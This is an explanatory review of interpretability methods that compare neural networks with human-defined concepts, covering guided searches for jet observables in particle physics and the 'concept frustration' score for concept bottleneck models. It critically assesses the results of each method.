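In *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2021) used five million simulated jets to compare two classifiers that distinguish W jets from ordinary jets. One was a small neural network that received six established observables. The other was a convolutional network that received each jet as a 32-by-32-cell image. Each was scored by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random W jet above a random ordinary jet. The network using the six observables scored 0.9504 and the image network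 scored 0.9531. The difference is only 27 pairs in every 10,000, but it is about nine times its statistical uncertainty. Since the observables are calculated from the same cells, the images must contain some useful information that the six observables leave out.

### Average decision ordering

To find out what the image network used, the researchers needed to know where the two classifiers disagreed. The AUC can't show this, because two classifiers can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. Faucett and colleagues therefore introduced average decision ordering (ADO):

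$$\mathrm{ADO}[f,g]=\frac{\text{pairs that } f \text{ and } g \text{ rank the same way}}{\text{all pairs of one W jet and one ordinary jet}}$$

Suppose there are two W jets, A and B, and two ordinary jets, P and Q.

| Jet | Image network's score | Score from the observables |
|---|---|---|
| A (W jet) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B (W jet) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| P (ordinary) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Q (ordinary) | 0.1 | 0.6 |

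Both classifiers rank A above P and Q. The image network ranks B below P and above Q, and the classifier that uses the observables does the reverse. The two classifiers therefore order two of the four pairs the same way, which gives an ADO of 0.5, the value expected from two unrelated rankings. Each classifier still ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so both have an AUC of 0.75.

The ADO depends only on the order of the scores, so two formulas that give different numbers in the same order count as identical. An observable that always ranks pairs the opposite way is just as informative, because reversing its sign would make it agree. The researchers therefore replace any ADO below 0.5 with 1 minus its value.

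### The guided search

The search starts from a set of observables and repeats four steps:

1. Train a small network on the observables chosen so far.
2. Collect the pairs that this network and the image network rank differently.
3. Calculate each candidate observable's ADO with the image network on those pairs alone.
4. Add the candidate with the highest ADO to the set.

In the example, the disputed pairs are B with P and B with Q. The search would choose a candidate whose values rank P first, B second and Q third, because it would agree with the image network on both pairs. Because the search copies the network's ranking, it also copies the network's mistake of ranking P, an ordinary jet, above B.

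The candidates were 7,545 energy flow polynomials, a family of formulas that physicists had designed to describe jets. Each formula adds up a product over every group of a certain number of cells. The product contains each cell's share *z* of the jet's momentum, raised to a power κ, and the angles θ between some of the cells, raised to a power β. A higher κ gives more weight to energetic particles, and a lower β gives relatively more weight to small angles. Starting from the six established observables, the search ranked this one first:

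$$\sum_{a,b,c,d} \sqrt{\theta_{ad}\,\theta_{ab}\,\theta_{bc}\,\theta_{ca}}\;\,(z_a z_b z_c z_d)^2$$

The sum is zero unless the jet has particles in at least three different directions, so it measures how far the jet departs from a pure two-prong shape. This formula uses κ = 2, but physicists usually prefer κ = 1 because such formulas are easier to calculate from theory. With κ = 1, the sum stays the same when a particle splits into two that continue in the same direction. For example, a share of 0.4 might become two shares of 0.2, which add up to the same amount. With κ = 2, that split reduces the particle's contribution from 0.16 to 0.08. According to Faucett and colleagues, physicists studying jets had previously overlooked formulas that combine κ = 2 with angles.

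The table shows how well the different sets of inputs performed.

| Input to the classifier | AUC | ADO with the image network |
|---|---|---|
| Jet mass alone | 0.898 | 0.807 |
| Six established observables | 0.9504 | 0.971 |
| The six and the new observable | 0.9528 | 0.971 |
| Mass, momentum and seven chosen candidates | 0.9528 | 0.974 |
| Mass, momentum and 486 candidates | 0.9535 | 0.978 |
| Jet images | 0.9531 | 1 |

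Adding one new observable brought the list's AUC level with the image network's, within the uncertainty. However, it hardly changed the ADO, so the two classifiers still ranked about 3% of pairs differently. Faucett and colleagues conclude that the list still misses some information.

Other candidates did almost as well. The third-ranked one counts the particles in the jet, which physicists already did to tell quark jets from gluon jets. It raised the AUC to 0.9525, and the candidate ranked 3,519th raised it to 0.9524. The best candidate with a κ of 1 reached only 0.9507. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the six observables lacked a kind of information that formulas with κ = 1 exclude, but much weaker evidence for any particular formula. Faucett and colleagues suggest that the top candidate improves the description of W jets, that the particle count improves the description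 of ordinary jets, and that either improvement helps to separate the two kinds of jet.

### Brute force and true labels

The researchers also ran the search from a list containing only the jet's mass and momentum, to see whether it could build a good set of observables almost from scratch. The AUC started at 0.9119, matched that of the six established observables after five additions, and matched that of the image network after seven. The first three additions all had a κ other than 1. This may be partly chance, because such formulas outnumbered those with a κ of 1 by four to one.

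A brute-force search trains a new classifier for every candidate at every step and keeps the best candidate. This was too slow for the full pool, so Faucett and colleagues limited it to 486 candidates. The brute-force search needed six additions, one fewer than the guided search, but the guided search finished before the brute-force search had completed its first step.

The researchers then replaced the image network's ranking with the true labels. This search looked for candidates that corrected the pairs the current classifier had ranked wrongly, and the AUC never rose above 0.951. Some W jets look just like ordinary jets, so even the best possible classifier would rank them below some ordinary jets. As the other errors are corrected, these pairs make up more and more of the set that guides the search. A good network ranks these pairs according to the evidence, so a search guided by the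 network does not favor candidates that reverse them.

In *Feature Selection with Distance Correlation*, Das, Kasieczka and Shih (2022) found that this advantage depends on the details of the search. They chose candidates using jets that the current classifier could not classify confidently, without first checking which pairs it had ranked wrongly. They scored the candidates with distance correlation, which is zero only when two sets of quantities are statistically independent. With this method, the true labels worked as well as a network's output. On the W jets, a search guided by labels matched the image network after eight additions and then surpassed it. Researchers can therefore use a learned model to show that a list is incomplete, but they may not need it to find the missing concepts.

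Das and colleagues also tested jets from top quarks, which tend to have three prongs. They set each classifier to keep 30% of the top jets and counted how many ordinary jets it rejected for each one it let through. A classifier using three basic observables and nine chosen polynomials rejected about 1,250. LorentzNet, a network that takes the individual particles as input, rejected about 2,200. The gap could mean that the pool of more than 7,000 polynomials lacks something, or that the search did not choose the best ones.

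Their results also show why a gap alone doesn't prove that a list is incomplete. A network trained on all the polynomials rejected only 844 ordinary jets, fewer than the classifier that used just nine of the polynomials. The full list included those nine, but the network failed to make good use of so many inputs.

As a control, Das and colleagues added polynomials at random, which improved performance, but less than either search did. Five runs of their search chose the same first six polynomials, and five of those six probe three-prong structure, as expected for top quarks. By the ninth addition, each run chose a different polynomial, so the early choices are more informative about the task than the later ones.

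### The limits of the candidate pool

The guided search can add only observables that people have already defined. Faucett and colleagues know of no way to automate the choice of candidates, and think doing so might be undesirable because the candidates give the result its physical meaning. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines explaining a model as connecting what it has learned to existing knowledge in the field. By this definition, a network that relies on a quantity physicists have no formula for remains unexplained until someone writes one.

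Some of the six established observables are ratios of polynomials, which the search could have found only if someone had added those ratios to the pool of candidates. The search also picks one candidate at a time, so it misses any two that are useful only together. Because it follows the network, it can't reveal a useful concept that the network has failed to learn.

Because the networks learned from simulated jets, the search can also find patterns that the simulator produces but real collisions lack. Translating the network into observables at least gives physicists a few named quantities to check against real data, which Faucett and colleagues regard as one of the method's main benefits.

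### Later work on jets

*Creating Simple, Interpretable Anomaly Detectors for New Physics in Jet Substructure* (2022) adapted the guided search to an autoencoder that detects unusual jets without a target specified in advance. Recent studies have mostly used other methods to compare networks with observables.

*Seeing Jets Like a Machine* (Vent, 2025) reported that three features inside a network captured its full ability to separate quark jets from gluon jets and correlated strongly with known observables. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) looked for short formulas that reproduce a classifier's output. But the classifiers used in this step received only observables from a list of seven, so the formulas could not reveal any observable missing from that list.

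*Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (2026) came closer to finding a missing observable. It measured which parts of a jet mattered most to three networks and compared the results with established observables. Most of the patterns were familiar, but one in a network called Particle Transformer had no direct counterpart in the literature, and the paper proposes it as a candidate new observable. So far the pattern is a set of moderate correlations, about 0.5 in magnitude. Turning it into a formula and adding it to the existing list would show whether it contributes anything new.

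According to *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026), networks that learn from the raw measurements generally separate jets more accurately than classifiers limited to a fixed set of hand-built observables, but few studies have examined how the networks reach their decisions. The paper suggests checking whether the groups of particles that matter most to a network also contribute most to known observables.

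### Models that must use named concepts

In particle physics, researchers compared a list with a network that was free to ignore it. A concept bottleneck model has to use the list. It first predicts a set of named concepts from the input, then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, used a simple version:

$$\hat c = Qa,\qquad \hat y = \sigma(w\cdot \hat c + b)$$

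Here *a* is an activation vector from a large pretrained network, and each row of the matrix *Q* is the direction for one named concept. The model multiplies the predicted concepts *ĉ* by the weights *w* to get the probability *ŷ*. A user can see how much each concept contributed to the answer, but the model may lose accuracy if the answer depends on a concept missing from the list.

A drop in accuracy doesn't show which concept is missing. Parisini and colleagues propose looking for hidden concepts that contradict the relationships among the listed ones. They call such a contradiction "concept frustration", after a similar conflict in the physics of magnets.

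### Two poles and a hidden depth

Imagine a traveller on a round Earth who knows only two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But if the traveller goes underground and each distance is measured along a sphere at the traveller's depth, both distances become shorter. On an Earth of radius 1, a traveller on the equator is 1.57 from each pole at the surface and 1.26 from each at a depth of 0.2. The traveller needs a third concept, depth, to explain why both distances fell at once.

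The rule for detecting such a conflict uses the signs of three similarities. Let *Z* be the similarity between the two known concepts, and let *S₁* and *S₂* be the similarities between each known concept and a hidden one. The three are frustrated if

$$\operatorname{sign}(Z)\neq\operatorname{sign}(S_1 S_2)$$

The table applies the rule to several combinations.

| Two known concepts | Hidden with first | Hidden with second | Frustrated? |
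|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | Aligned | Opposed | No |
| Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Yes |
| Aligned | Aligned | Aligned | No |
| Aligned | Aligned | Opposed | Yes |

Depth belongs in the second row, because it is opposed to both distances while they are opposed to each other.

In a trained model, the known concepts are the directions in *Q*, and the candidates for hidden concepts are the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same activations. For each pair of known concepts, Parisini and colleagues take the largest value of |*S₁S₂*| among the latents that break the sign rule. The score is the average of these maximums over all pairs and lies between 0 and 1.

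### Weighting similarity by the task

The pretrained network's activations contain much that is irrelevant to the task, and two concept directions may look opposed only because they differ in these irrelevant parts. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers and only the first affects the answer. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8, but their similarity is 1 if only the first number is counted.

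To find out which parts matter, Parisini and colleagues train another small network that predicts the answer directly from the activations, without the bottleneck. For each input, the gradient *g* shows how a small change in each activation would change this network's output before the final σ. They then replace the ordinary product of two directions, *q·d*, with

$$q^{\top}\bar F d,\qquad \bar F=\text{average of } p(1-p)\,g g^{\top}$$

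where *p* is the predicted probability. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the network is undecided, and the average includes only inputs for which *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8. Dividing by the lengths of the two directions, measured in the same way, gives a similarity between −1 and 1.

### Simulated worlds

Parisini and colleagues tested the score on a simulated round Earth and a flat one, where depth has no effect on the distances to the poles. The task was to determine whether a buried treasure lay within a certain distance of a fixed point. Over 50 simulations of each world, the task-weighted score averaged 0.198 on the round Earth and 0.126 on the flat one (p = 0.0054). Without task weighting, the scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.118).

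The researchers tried five ranges of *p* and kept the one with the strongest result, so 0.0054 is somewhat too favourable. However, the round Earth scored higher with all five ranges. The flat Earth's score is far from zero, even though the flat Earth was meant to have no frustration.

A more serious problem is that the simulated round Earth doesn't have the pattern of correlations that the story requires. At any one depth, one distance grows as the other shrinks, but a change in depth moves both in the same direction. The simulation draws depths evenly between the surface and the centre, so under the formulas that Parisini and colleagues give, the two distances have a weak positive correlation overall, about 0.14. Depth is negatively correlated with both, so by the sign rule the three correlations are not frustrated. The score detected some difference between the two worlds, but it is unclear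 whether that difference was frustration.

A second simulation controlled the correlations directly. It used 600 artificial datasets with 50 concepts each, of which 10 to 40 were known.

| Hidden concepts | Weighted score | Accuracy with the bottleneck | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the known ones | 0.016 | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| Consistent with them | 0.028 | 71.8% | 93.6% |
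| Frustrated | 0.037 | 69.9% | 93.6% |

The score was highest under frustration, as intended. It also rose when the hidden concepts were correlated with the known ones but fully consistent with them, so a researcher with a single score of 0.03 could not tell which case applied.

Most of the loss in accuracy also appeared without frustration. Parisini and colleagues derive a formula for the accuracy of the best possible classifier that sees only the known concepts:

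$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{s}{r}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the part of the task that the known concepts can predict, and *r* is the standard deviation of the rest. If the two are equal, the accuracy is 75%. Known concepts can partly predict hidden concepts that are correlated with them. In these simulations, this usually raises *s* and leaves *r* unchanged, so the best possible accuracy should usually be higher than with independent concepts. But the trained models did worse than with independent concepts, and their errors in predicting the known concepts were about 20 to 30 times as large. They were evidently far from the best possible models, so much of the drop in accuracy probably came from difficulties in training.

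### Sarcastic headlines, gulls and terns

Parisini and colleagues also ran tests on real data. The first task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which are opposed, and the hidden one was the intensity of the sentiment, which rises with both. The second task was to tell gulls from terns in 887 pictures. White upperparts and a gull-like shape tend to occur together, but the hidden concept, a solid wing pattern, is positively correlated with white upperparts and negatively correlated with a gull-like shape.

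For each task, the researchers trained one bottleneck model with the two known concepts and another with all three. They compared the frustration score for those two concepts in both models.

| Task | Score, two concepts | Score, three concepts | Accuracy, two concepts | Accuracy, three concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.045 | 0.005 | 72.8% | 80.5% |
| Gulls and terns | 0.068 | 0.006 | 63.9% | 75.5% |

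The scores fell in both tasks when the third concept was included (p = 0.0488 each time). The unweighted scores did not change significantly, and the gains in accuracy were not significant either. The evidence is weak because each p-value comes from ten training runs that shared most of their data.

The experiments also don't rule out that adding any useful third concept would make the first two easier to learn and lower the score. To show that frustration matters, the researchers would need to add a concept that is equally relevant to the task but consistent with the other two, and check that the score falls less.

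### Missing concepts that frustration cannot find

In both tasks, the researchers already knew the third concept and had chosen it because its correlations formed a frustrated pattern. When nobody knows the missing concept, the method can only point to a latent, and someone still has to work out what that latent represents. A hidden concept may also have no latent to represent it, because *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that even large dictionaries are not yet a reliable inventory of a network's features.

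The sign rule misses an important concept if it is unrelated to the listed concepts or consistent with all of them, because such a concept causes no conflict. The guided search for observables does not require a conflict, because it looks for anything that explains the network's different rankings.

Task weighting can also make the score miss hidden concepts. Suppose the answer depends on a weighted sum of the activations, so that the same direction controls the prediction for every input. Each concept then either raises or lowers the prediction, and the weighted similarity between any two concepts is exactly 1 or −1. If two known concepts both raise the prediction, they are aligned with each other, and a hidden concept is either aligned with both or opposed to both. The sign rule therefore always holds, and the score is zero whatever the list leaves out. In the 600 artificial datasets, the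 answer depended on a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise, which may explain why the average scores there stayed below 0.04.
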